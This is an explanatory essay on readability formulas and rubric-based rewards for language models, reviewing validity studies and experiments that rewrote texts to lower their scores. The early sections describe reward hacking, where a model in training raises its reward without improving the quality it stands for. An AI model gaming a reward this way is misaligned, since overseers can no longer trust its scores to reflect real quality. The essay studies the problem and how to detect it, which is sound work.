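# Surface-feature text metrics as reward signals and how they have been gamed

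## How readability formulas and rubric rewards turn text into a number

A surface-feature text metric scores a text on properties that a person or a program can detect without understanding it, such as word length, total length, the number of bullet points or the presence of a stock phrase. Readability formulas, which are among the oldest of these metrics, are equations that use a few surface features to estimate how hard a text is to read. Teachers, publishers, armed forces and the drafters of insurance policies and tax forms have relied on them. More recently, the developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have used text scores to train a model to write whatever scores well. Some of these scores are simple counts, while others come from a second language model that grades the text against a list of criteria.

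People usually compute such a score to find out whether a leaflet is clear or an essay is well written. Clarity is what educational and psychological testing calls a construct, a quality one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Average sentence length is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the construct. A proxy may correlate closely with its construct across existing texts and still fail on texts written with the proxy in mind.

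### The Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch, an American advocate of plain English, built a first formula in a 1943 doctoral dissertation to predict the difficulty of adult reading matter. In that version, as an article from Oxford University Press (2019) recounts, names and personal pronouns made a text count as more readable, and prefixes and suffixes made it count as less so. Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, moved to a simpler pair of features, sentence length and syllables per word. The result is Flesch Reading Ease:

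Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 100. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch gives average scores of 92 for comics, 52 for *Time* magazine, 32 for the *Harvard Law Review* and minus 6 for the United States Internal Revenue Code.

The other formula in wide use came out of the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who had to learn from them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, refitted Flesch's two features so that the answer comes out directly as an American school grade. Their equation is now known as the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

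Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A passage of 100 words in 5 sentences, with 150 syllables, has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its grade is therefore 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 9.9. Its Reading Ease is 59.6, just below the 60 that Flesch set as the minimum for plain English.

The weights in these equations come from regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best predict a measured outcome from a set of counts. For the Navy formula, that outcome was comprehension. Kincaid and colleagues gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, which placed each of them at a grade level, and then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage received the grade at which half the readers could restore at least 35 percent of the missing words. There were eighteen passages, averaging 170 words,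 and the weights were chosen to fit their grades as closely as possible. Some predictions still missed by more than three grades. A passage on when to salute tested at grade 5.8, but the formula puts it at 9.3, and one on the distribution and ownership of stores tested at 16.0, but the formula puts it at 12.7.

A regression can use a feature that predicts difficulty without causing it. In 1928, for example, Vogel and Washburne took 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked, and searched for features that would predict the reading-test scores of the children who liked each book. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) lists the four counts used in the equation: different words, prepositions, uncommon words and clauses. Prepositions were included because they improved the prediction, but removing them from a book would not necessarily make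 it easier to read.

The same caution applies to sentence length, which is the easier of the formula's two features to manipulate. If a writer splits each of the five sentences in the worked example in two and keeps every word, the passage averages 10 words per sentence and its grade drops from 9.9 to 6.0, whether or not any reader finds it easier. Shuffling the words within each sentence into nonsense would leave the grade unchanged. Kincaid and colleagues noted that a rewriter can "simply cut sentences in two", and that two other military formulas had an advantage here because they left sentence length out. They kept it because it predicted comprehension. In a related formula they fitted to the same data, adding sentence length raised the share of variation explained from 41.6 to 57.6 percent.

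### From a score to a reward

A language model produces text piece by piece, and its internal settings determine how probable each continuation is. Reinforcement learning changes those settings using rewards. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. In a common version of the method, the training program compares each reward with the average for that prompt, then adjusts the settings so that answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the average is 0.6, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the last two. The program repeats this process over many prompts, without using any information about why an answer earned its reward.

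In mathematics and programming, the reward can be a check on correctness, since a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code. Most writing cannot be checked this way, so developers have to find a proxy. They can compute a readability formula or another count. They can also train a reward model, for which people mark which of two answers they prefer and the model learns from those choices to score a single answer. Or they can use an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade text. The simplest instruction asks for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10.

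A rubric breaks that overall mark into parts. It is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics specific to each prompt to train models on medical and scientific questions, where quality depends on several considerations at once, and reported better results than with judges that gave one overall mark. There are various ways to combine the verdicts. The basic one is a weighted fraction:

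Rubric reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

For example, a rubric for answering a patient who asks how to take a new medicine might have three criteria: the answer states the dose (weight 5), warns against alcohol (weight 3), and tells the patient when to call a doctor (weight 2). An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. Adding one sentence that warns against alcohol raises the score to 1.0.

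All three criteria in this example are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by containing something. The added warning may be just what the patient needed, but it would raise the reward by the same 0.3 at the end of a rambling answer that few patients would finish, because no criterion covers rambling. The weighted fraction depends only on the listed criteria, just as a readability formula's result depends only on its two ratios.

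The Navy formula's weights came from readers' test results, whereas a rubric's weights are usually the judgement of the person or model that wrote it. Syllable counts vary little between counters, but a rubric needs a judge, whose verdict is itself a proxy for whether the answer meets the criterion. However, a rubric can include criteria that are not surface features, such as "states the correct dose", which a judge that understands the answer can apply properly and a formula cannot. This advantage depends largely on whether LLM judges respond to what a criterion means or to the surface features that usually accompany it.

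### Describing, choosing and setting a target

The same score can serve three purposes. It can describe a text, as Flesch did with *Time* and the tax code. It can also be used to choose among existing texts. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) mentions American states that would consider a series of school readers only if it met certain formula criteria. Finally, a score can be a target for writers. The technical orders for the C-5A, a US Air Force transport aircraft, had to score at tenth grade or below on a formula much like the Navy's.

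The equation stays the same from one purpose to the next, but the way the texts are produced changes. Bruce and colleagues list conditions under which a formula could be valid, including that the text be "honestly written", meaning that its writer had some aim other than the score. A manual that an editor has revised down to tenth grade fails that condition, unlike a magazine article written without the formula in mind. Choosing among texts falls between these cases. A buyer who picks the best-scoring book from those already published is choosing among books that nobody wrote to score well, but once publishers learn the buyer's rule, they have a reason to edit towards it.

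In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch advises writers to shorten words and sentences "until you get the score you want". He argues that readers must hold the parts of a sentence in suspense until a full stop or similar break lets them sum up the meaning, so long sentences cause mental work and shortening them removes it. Anderson and Davison deny that the features in the formulas have much direct influence on comprehension. They regard them as correlates of difficulty at best, and so as poor guides for an editor. They add that leading scholars of readability had long warned against revising by formula, and that publishers took little notice. Changing a text to improve its score will often help the reader as a side effect if Flesch is right about the cause, but only by luck if Anderson and Davison are right.

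Rubrics have gone through the same change in use as readability formulas, but in much less time. Gunjal and colleagues note that researchers first used prompt-specific rubrics in benchmarks, which describe how well a finished model performs, and they propose using them as rewards. A developer can also use a rubric to choose between answers, by having a model write ten and keeping the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric score a target in a strong sense, because each round of training moves the model towards whatever scored well in the previous one.

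### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

Economists and social scientists had described the general problem by the 1970s. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relation that predicted how much money the British public would want to hold. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with the use of interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, but still held for narrow money. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls the same pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, with the central bank's preferred measure almost always failing worst.

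Goodhart made the observation in a joking footnote to a 1975 Sydney conference paper, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as *Problems of Monetary Management*. In the original wording, reproduced in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more general version that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

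The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluations of public programmes, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell reached it first. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's cases is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors' pay depended on pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but lost their value when the scores became the goal.

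Goodhart's law describes a measure that no longer tracks what it used to track, while the second half of Campbell's law describes damage to the thing being measured. Applied to prose, this would mean that a good readability score no longer indicates a clear text, and that texts become less clear because their writers are chasing the score.

Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the quality it stands for. Reward hacking is gaming by a policy during training, where the reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. It requires no intention to cheat, because the training procedure reinforces whatever earned the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimisation as the use of a metric that can improve a system to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful, so a good deal of real improvement can come first. Researchers cannot locate that point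 from the reward alone, because the reward keeps rising. They need a second measurement that was not used in training, and they often take it from a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel of judges than the training judge whose grades served as the reward.

Several kinds of evidence can help determine how far rubric rewards repeat the failures of readability formulas and where they avoid them. Validity studies compare the older scores with what readers actually understand, and in rewriting experiments, researchers revise texts to improve the score and then test readers again. Field records show what writers did when a law, contract or purchasing rule made a score matter. Adversarial tests, in which people try to fool essay-scoring software, show how far a determined writer can raise a score without writing well. To test LLM judges, researchers change the surface of an answer but not its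 substance and check whether the grade changes. Only training experiments can catch reward hacking as it happens, by tracking the reward and an independent measure of quality over the same run.

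## Whether readability scores measure readability

Psychological testing has the same difficulty as readability research because intelligence and anxiety, like clarity, are constructs, or qualities that cannot be observed directly. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and found that it had to distinguish four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the type that applies to constructs.

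Validating a test is simple when there is a clear outcome to predict. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who gives people the test, measures the outcome independently and computes the correlation between the two. A bank could check a clerical aptitude test this way, against the errors its clerks later make. Construct validity matters when no single outcome would settle whether the test measures what it is meant to. The test then needs several kinds of evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to predictions about similar ones.

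In *Validity*, Messick (1987) went further and argued that construct validity is the only type of validity. On this view, validity belongs to the way people interpret and use a score, so evidence for one use does not automatically support another. Messick returned to the theory in a 1989 chapter, which Shepard calls a landmark in *Evaluating Test Validity*. Testing specialists still use Messick's names for two faults. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of the construct, as an arithmetic test would if it contained only addition. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects scores, such as when weak readers fail an arithmetic test because its problems are written in dense prose.

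### What the formulas leave out and what they pick up

Readability formulas rely on sentence length and word difficulty. Bruce and colleagues list many things that make a text hard and that these measures reflect only indirectly, including the number of inferences a reader must make, the complexity of the ideas and the knowledge the writer assumes. One of their examples is *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a picture book with short words and simple sentences that scores at grade 2.7 on a formula for children's books. Some fourth-graders still find it difficult because the boy in the story repeats a shopping list, sometimes to remember it and sometimes to work out where he went wrong, and the reader has to notice which. *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* (Giles, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which two formulas rated Plato's *Parmenides*, a notoriously abstract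 dialogue, as suitable for grades four to eight.

The formulas also don't account for differences between readers. Bruce and colleagues quote a passage in Black Vernacular English from a reading programme, in which a character "got hisself a lightweight gig". A formula gives the passage a single score, although readers who know the dialect find it easy to read and others have to puzzle out the words.

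Word length can vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Anderson and Davison cite an estimate that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, of which about 139,000 are compounds or derivatives that a reader can work out from their parts, such as "helplessness" and "unladylike". These words make up a larger share of rarer vocabulary, so many long, rare words are not hard. A syllable count scores "unladylike" as four and "tort" as one, although "tort" is the word a child is unlikely to know.

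The scores are crude, but they can still predict how well readers will handle a text if the sources of difficulty they miss usually occur alongside long words and long sentences.

### The validation record

According to Bruce and colleagues, many of the hundreds of readability formulas were validated only against earlier formulas. The early formulas in turn took their standard of difficulty from the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a set of school passages with questions. The lessons were practice exercises, and their compilers never meant them to measure comprehension or text difficulty, or to represent readers of other ages and backgrounds.

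Flesch conceded in the 1948 article, as quoted by Giles, that children's answers to test questions were "not the best criterion for general readability". Flesch wrote that data on how easily adults read selected passages would have been far better but that nobody had collected any, so the revised formula again relied on the children's lessons. Giles adds that researchers revising the lessons in the 1970s judged the lessons' grade norms out of date.

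When the evidence for a readability formula is weak, showing that it agrees with another formula adds little. Two formulas that both count long words and long sentences will tend to agree whether or not either tracks comprehension, and Cronbach and Meehl gave less weight to this kind of agreement. The Navy formula has stronger evidence because its weights came from sailors' own test results.

In 1976 George Klare, a leading historian of the field, reviewed studies that checked the formulas against readers' actual performance. Bruce and colleagues report that 39 of the 65 studies found a positive correlation between a formula's estimates and an independent measure such as reading speed or comprehension. Among the studies that used comprehension rather than speed, only half found one. Klare also warned that journals were more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, which suggests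 that the true proportion was lower.

This tally is crude evidence because it counts large and small studies equally and doesn't show how strong the correlations were. A moderately good formula could easily fail to show a clear correlation in a small study. Still, 39 out of 65 is a poor result for formulas that legislators and school boards were by then treating as standards.

The critics' most striking result is also one of their weakest. Lockman (1956) computed Flesch Reading Ease for nine sets of instructions for psychological tests and asked 171 naval cadets to rate how understandable they were. The rank correlation was −0.65, which Bruce and colleagues call strong "but in the wrong direction", since the cadets tended to rate instructions as less understandable when the formula scored them as easier. The number of cadets is respectable, but the correlation is across only nine texts, so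 it would have to reach about 0.70 in either direction to pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. The cadets also gave opinions rather than taking a comprehension test. Lockman's paper, *A Note on Measuring Understandability*, drew the milder conclusion that the scores and the ratings "were not measuring the same thing", and proposed the ratings as a supplement to the formula.

### Averages and individual readers

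Some studies, however, have found very high correlations. Vogel and Washburne's 1928 formula predicted reading levels that correlated 0.85 with the average test scores of the children who had liked each book. In 1966, John Bormuth accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variance in readers' responses to a set of texts.

Anderson and Davison think this evidence only appears strong. One of their two reasons is the wide range of texts studied. Almost any text feature will produce high correlations when the texts range from first-grade primers to high-school physics, but a seventh-grade teacher is not choosing between a primer and a physics book. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated Bormuth's study in 1975 with seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the text features accounted for only 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

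Anderson and Davison's other reason is that researchers averaged the readers' scores by grade before fitting the formula. Suppose that differences between texts contribute 1 unit of variance to pupils' scores, that differences between pupils contribute 9, and that a formula predicts the text differences perfectly. The formula then explains 10 percent of the variance in individual scores. If the researcher first averages the scores of 36 pupils on each text, the pupils' contribution shrinks to 9 ÷ 36, or 0.25, and the same formula explains 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance in the averages. Anderson and Davison would not be surprised by a gap of about this size in real data, with the best formulas explaining perhaps 10 percent of the variance among individuals. That figure is a guess, as they say the proper analysis had not been done.

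Averaging also hides cases where a feature matters only for some readers or texts. Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) found that the relation between sentence length and comprehension varied with the text's grade and school subject, but almost all formulas apply the same weights to a science chapter and a story.

Defenders of the formulas had usually made more modest claims than the ones critics attacked. Klare and Jeanne Chall, co-creator of the Dale-Chall formula, read the evidence as showing that vocabulary and sentence complexity account for much of the difference in how well people understand texts. They treated a score as a rough prediction. Anderson and Davison acknowledge that readability scholars also warned against applying the formulas to poetry or mathematics. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, a survey for plain-language practitioners, also defends the formulas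 as useful predictors of average difficulty.

The defenders have a reasonable case on that narrower claim. An agency that sends one leaflet to a million households has little need to predict how any particular reader will do, and a librarian sorting a mixed donation of books faces a wide range of difficulty. For these users, the averaged, wide-range correlations are close to the right ones. Anderson and Davison reply that almost all users are teachers and librarians trying to match books to individuals or small groups. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who uses the scores and for what, which Messick treats as part of validity.

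### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

Selzer's critique for teachers of business writing, *Readability Is a Four-Letter Word* (1981), had already made Anderson and Davison's point about correlates and causes. Defenders of readability scores largely agreed. Chall wrote in 1996 that difficult passages contain hard words "because the ideas they express are difficult and abstract", while easy passages contain familiar words because they deal with familiar, concrete ideas. Anderson and Davison say almost the same thing, that a text full of unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and that the text is hard mainly because the reader doesn't know the topic.

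If this is right, a text's vocabulary reflects how difficult its subject is. That would explain why the formulas predict difficulty as well as they do, and why replacing the words might leave most of the difficulty in place.

Anderson and Davison review experiments that tested whether harder words make a text harder to understand. In one set, researchers replaced between a sixth and a third of the content words in school texts with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind" and "flora" for "plants". Vocabulary difficulty accounted for an average of only 4 percent of the variance in comprehension. In another experiment, children who had definitely learned the twelve difficult words in a story understood it no better than children who had not. A third group of researchers did improve comprehension by teaching 108 difficult words, but it took 75 half-hour lessons over five months. Anderson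 and Davison also allow that long words probably slow down children who have trouble breaking words into parts.

The evidence on sentence length is mixed. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" could mean that moving the switch put the lights out, or that somebody moved it because they had gone out. Joining the sentences with "because" makes clear which event caused the other, but it also turns two short sentences into one longer one. In the studies that Anderson and Davison cite, readers from fifth grade to college understood relations that could run either way better when the text included the connecting word, although a readability formula would score that text as harder.

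Flesch's theory that long sentences burden the memory is partly right. Elderly adults found "What I did interested my grandchildren" harder to paraphrase than "My grandchildren watched what I did". Readers of the first sentence must hold a whole clause in mind before they reach the main verb, which supports Flesch's idea of suspended meaning. But both sentences have six words, so the burden depends on how the sentence is arranged, which average sentence length does not measure.

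### The condition that a text be honestly written

Having collected their examples of failure, Bruce and colleagues looked for the assumption that each had broken. They arrived at six conditions for using a formula, and noted that designers of formulas had published similar lists:

- Readers can take as long as they like over the text, unlike viewers of television captions, which disappear.
- The text is honestly written, to serve some purpose other than a good score.
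- Higher-level structure, such as the organisation of an argument or the intentions of characters, can be ignored.
- The reader's purpose makes no difference, so that skimming, taking a test and reading for pleasure all count as the same.
- Averages across many texts and readers are informative about one text and one reader.
- The readers resemble those on whom researchers validated the formula.

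Most of these conditions concern the match between a text, its readers and the original study, and a user could check them by looking at the text and asking who will read it. Whether a text is honestly written is harder to check because it depends on how the text was produced, which may not be visible in the result. For example, two leaflets might both score at sixth grade, one because its subject is simple and the other because an editor split a difficult explanation into short sentences. When few people edit for the score, leaflets of the second kind are rare, and a sixth-grade score is a fair sign that a leaflet is easy to read. Once an agency requires that score, such leaflets may become common, which would make the score weaker evidence.

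This is the condition that Chall's explanation needs. Hard words indicate hard ideas only while writers choose words to suit their ideas. A writer who chooses them to suit the formula breaks the connection, and the regression weights, which came from texts where it held, no longer apply. (Whether readers end up better or worse off is a matter for experiments on rewritten texts.)

The condition also affects how far to trust the validation studies. Anderson and Davison remark that much of the later research used school texts that editors had fitted to a certain grade, while the 1928 study did not. If publishers edit schoolbooks to suit a formula and label them by grade, the formula's scores may match the labels mostly because the publishers edited carefully.

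Bruce and colleagues concluded that nearly all uses of readability formulas break at least one of the conditions, and said they knew of no area where a formula both met the conditions and improved on an intuitive estimate. This goes further than their evidence, because they show by example that each condition can fail but not how large the resulting error usually is, and a prediction can still be accurate when its assumptions don't quite hold.

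### Recent tests against judgments and eye movements

Computational linguists have since re-examined the question with larger datasets, partly because developers of automatic text simplification often report a formula score as evidence that their systems work. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) compared eight formulas and 1,066 other features, from word frequencies to overlap between neighbouring sentences, with people's ratings of simplified English. The ratings covered 600 sentences, each rated by 15 crowd workers, and 500 paragraphs, each rated by three judges.

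The strongest correlations with rated simplicity were low: 0.22 for sentences, for the change in the number of conjunctions, and 0.30 for paragraphs, for the change in word count. The latter accounts for about 9 percent of the variance. These were the best results from more than a thousand candidates, and a search that large would be expected to produce some high correlations by chance. None of the eight formulas was among the top ten for simplicity in either dataset. The measures mostly correlated with others of their own type. Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a clear definition of what it is trying to measure. However, raters may disagree about what counts as simple, and noisy ratings lower every correlation.

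Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, got better results for the formulas, using more varied texts. They compared more than 20 metrics with readability labels in five English datasets, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the metric orders every pair of texts as the labels do and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. The correlations for Flesch Reading Ease ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 in absolute value. Simple counts often did as well as the formulas or better. The best traditional metric across all five datasets was the number of difficult words, with an average rank of 8.6, while the best formula averaged 11.0.

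Language models did much better. Belem and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, three different sets of instructions for judging readability. These three versions took the top three places, with average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2 and correlations of up to 0.73. The reasons people gave for their labels may explain why. In a sample of 90 explanations of "why" questions, people most often mentioned wording, which a formula partly captures. But they also called a text elementary because it used analogies and examples, or graduate-level because its topic belonged in a university course, and the formulas don't measure either of these.

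However, these labels record what people took to be the level of a text, or in some of the datasets the level its writer had aimed at. They are not evidence that anybody understood it. A language model that recognises a topic as university chemistry can match such a label without estimating how hard the prose is to read. (How far the judgments of language models follow meaning rather than surface features is a larger question, on which researchers have run separate tests.)

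*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) provides the data that Flesch wanted in 1948. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, as they read newspaper articles. The articles contained 162 paragraphs, each in its original form and in a version that experienced language teachers had simplified using their judgment rather than a formula. On average, 106 people read each version. The researchers measured how long readers' eyes rested on each word, how many words they skipped and how often they went back.

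The simpler versions were easier to read. Native speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less on each word, and non-native speakers about 32 milliseconds less. Gruteke Klein and colleagues then asked whether a readability score could predict which simplifications had helped most. For every paragraph and sentence, they calculated how much the score and the reading measures differed between the two versions, then correlated those differences. Because both versions have nearly the same content, the correlation doesn't reflect how well a score distinguishes easy topics from hard ones.

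They tested 20 scoring methods, including six traditional formulas, two commercial systems used by American schools and test developers (Lexile and TextEvaluator), and six language models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken these three. Most of the correlations were low, and many were not statistically significant. The commercial systems did especially badly, and newer methods showed no sign of doing better than older ones. Average word length and word frequency, two of the simplest surface features, generally matched or beat the best of the scoring methods. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it. If a language model gives the next word a probability of 1 in 8, its surprisal is 3 bits, and at 1 in 16 it is 4.

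This is arguably a severe test of the formulas. The teachers' edits were modest, shortening the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9, and a narrow range lowers correlations, as it did for Rodriguez and Hansen. The readers were adults and the texts were all news. Ease of reading is also only part of readability. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which large differences in ease barely affected how well native speakers answered questions afterwards.

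Even so, their results help explain why Llama 3.3 70B came top in one study and did poorly in the other, where it was one of the six language models tested. The first study used human labels as its outcome and the second used eye movements, and they also made different comparisons. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues stopped controlling for content and correlated scores with reading measures across all the texts, most methods did better, and the traditional formulas gained most. Part of the formulas' apparent success therefore comes from differences in topic. That makes them useful to a teacher choosing between a book on volcanoes and one on tax law, but much less useful to an editor choosing between two drafts on the same subject, or in reinforcement learning, where the competing answers all respond to the same prompt.

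## Experiments that rewrote texts to improve their scores

Several American teams between the 1960s and the 1980s revised texts to lower their readability scores, then tested readers on both versions to see whether the revised ones were easier to understand. Others analyzed how each change in publishers' existing revisions affected the meaning.

### Splitting a sentence about bark

Editors adapted the texts in the Science Research Associates Skillbuilders, a series of school reading materials, to fit the formulas. Alice Davison and five colleagues examined the adaptations in a 1980 report. Bruce and colleagues take a passage about trees from that report. One sentence in the original was "If given a chance before another fire comes ..." The adapted version ends that sentence after "wounds" and adds a new one, "It will grow new bark over the burned part."

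The original has 23 words and 29 syllables. The adaptation has 24 words, also with 29 syllables, in two sentences. Their Flesch-Kincaid grades are:

Original = 0.39 × 23 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 23) − 15.59 = 8.3

Adapted = 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 24) − 15.59 = 3.3

Shorter sentences account for 4.3 grades of the improvement. The remaining 0.6 comes from replacing "by growing" with "It will grow", which spreads three syllables over three words instead of two. The formula is meant for longer passages, where splitting one sentence would change the grade much less, but an editor can rewrite every sentence this way.

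The word "by" showed that growing bark is how the tree heals. Without it, readers must infer this, and a child could reasonably think the bark grows after the wound has healed. Bruce and colleagues say the adapted text may be harder than the original, but they are judging the wording and cite no test of readers on the sentence.

Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, analysed four texts in the same way, comparing each original, intended mainly for adults, with an adaptation for less skilled readers. They considered why the adapter had made each change. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences and replacing vocabulary, may have been attempts to reach a certain score. These were not always the most successful changes, and some made the text harder to understand. Other changes could not have been made for the score alone, because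 they concerned the order of ideas, the background knowledge a reader would need, or a choice between sentence structures of the same length. The best adaptations came from adapters who behaved like conscientious writers. The analysts again judged the difficulty themselves, and Davison and Kantor called for experiments to establish what makes a text readable.

### Two stories for second-graders

Green and Olsen (1986), in *Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials*, tested 58 second-graders in Rantoul, Illinois, using two picture-book stories that publishers had adapted for school readers. Such adaptation typically lowers a book by one or two grade levels.

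In one story, a herd of hippos waits every morning for Little Hippo to wake up "so they could take care of him". The adapted version replaces this clause with a separate sentence, "They wanted to take care of him", which no longer gives a reason for the waiting. Later in the original, Little Hippo is cross, refuses his lily pads and corn, and wishes the others would stop watching everything he does. In the adaptation, he doesn't want anyone to bring him food or take care of him. Green and Olsen thought children would recognise a wish for privacy, but would find it irrational for a character to reject all food and care.

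The children understood both versions about equally well. Those who read an original answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, and those who read an adaptation answered 56 percent. Twice as many children said the original was harder as said the adaptation was, usually because of its words, but 33 preferred the original and 20 preferred the adaptation. In the weakest group of readers, nine out of ten preferred the original of the other story, about a dog who refuses to sleep in his new doghouse.

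The study could easily have missed a difference of several points in either direction, because only about 25 children read each version and individual scores ranged from 3.5 to 82 percent. The dog story also confuses the comparison because its publisher went well beyond simplifying words and sentences, cutting 190 words of detail and whole episodes. Still, many of the children the adaptations were supposed to help found them duller, and there was no sign that they understood them better.

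### Six grades easier for Navy recruits

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, ran a much larger test for the US Navy. The Navy had an estimated 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 pages a year, too many to test on sailors. Scoring the pages with a formula was a cheap substitute, provided that lowering the score made the text easier to understand.

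Duffy and U'Ren took eight passages from a standard reading test and revised them in two ways. To simplify the vocabulary, they replaced 26 percent of the content words with words from lists of common words. To simplify the sentences, they allowed only simple sentences with no more than two phrases, which cut the average length from 21.3 words to 9.8. They prepared four versions of each passage to test the revisions separately and together. The originals averaged grade 11.5 on the Navy formula. Simpler vocabulary lowered the average to 10.1, simpler sentences to 7.3, and both together to 5.5.

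The readers were male recruits, mostly aged 17 to 20. In the first experiment, 230 of them saw the questions before reading each passage, much like a technician looking up a fact in a manual. Simpler vocabulary raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, but simpler sentences made no significant difference. The weaker readers did slightly worse on the fully simplified passages than on the originals.

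Perhaps the recruits had enough time to work through even difficult text. In the second experiment, 571 recruits took the test in just over half the time. Simpler vocabulary raised the weakest group's score from 26.0 to 30.7 percent. The versions with only their sentences simplified produced the lowest scores, but the difference was not significant. For the third experiment, Duffy and U'Ren replaced the multiple-choice questions with the method that had produced the Navy formula, and 124 recruits filled in blanks that replaced every fifth word of two passages. Scores on the fully simplified passages were only 1.5 percentage points higher than on the originals.

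The fourth experiment found a substantial gain. This time, 244 recruits read each passage without knowing the questions, as a student does, and the weaker readers did 13 percent better when the vocabulary was simpler. However, simplifying only the vocabulary had improved the readability score less than any other revision. Simplifying the sentences as well took another four and a half grades off the score but made the gain smaller.

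Duffy and U'Ren had to show that their questions could detect differences in difficulty, so they compared the eight passages using answers from the first and fourth experiments. Among the originals, passages with higher grade levels tended to get fewer correct answers, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.57. Among the fully simplified versions, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.84. The correlations nearly disappeared when only the vocabulary had changed, and any correlation across eight passages is imprecise. The questions could therefore detect that one passage was harder than another, and the formula could roughly predict which. Yet lowering a passage by six gr
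ades barely changed how well recruits understood it. This result would be expected if long words and sentences mostly accompany difficult subjects, as Chall and others had argued.

The quality of the revisions may also have affected the results. One passage describes Spanish soldiers leaving a city by night and passing a heap of bodies that "too plainly told where the strife had been hottest". In the version with simpler sentences, the heap is "another reminder" of the battle, and a separate sentence says the fighting had been worst there, so the reader must infer that the heap is evidence of this. The version with simpler vocabulary wrongly replaces the army's "van", meaning its leading troops, with its "look-out". A better editor might have reached the same score with less damage to the text, and the results might then have shown some benefit from the shorter words.

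Earlier experiments also produced small effects. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1962 study in which E. B. Coleman revised part of a psychology textbook following Flesch's advice. One version averaged 38.6 words per sentence and another 15.4, but the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant. In 1974, Siegel and colleagues simplified technical materials by 3.5 grades and found a marginal effect in one of three experiments. When Klare surveyed the field in 1963, he found only six controlled studies that manipulated word or sentence difficulty. One had a positive result, which came from simpler vocabulary.

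### Revisions that did help

Other researchers found clear gains from rewriting texts, but they had usually changed more than the features that a readability formula measures. Robert and Veda Charrow's *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979) studied the standard instructions that judges read to juries. According to Anderson and Davison, it compared two ways of revising them, one of which was to simplify words and shorten sentences to improve the readability score. People recalled these revisions no better than the original instructions, and they recalled some of them less well.

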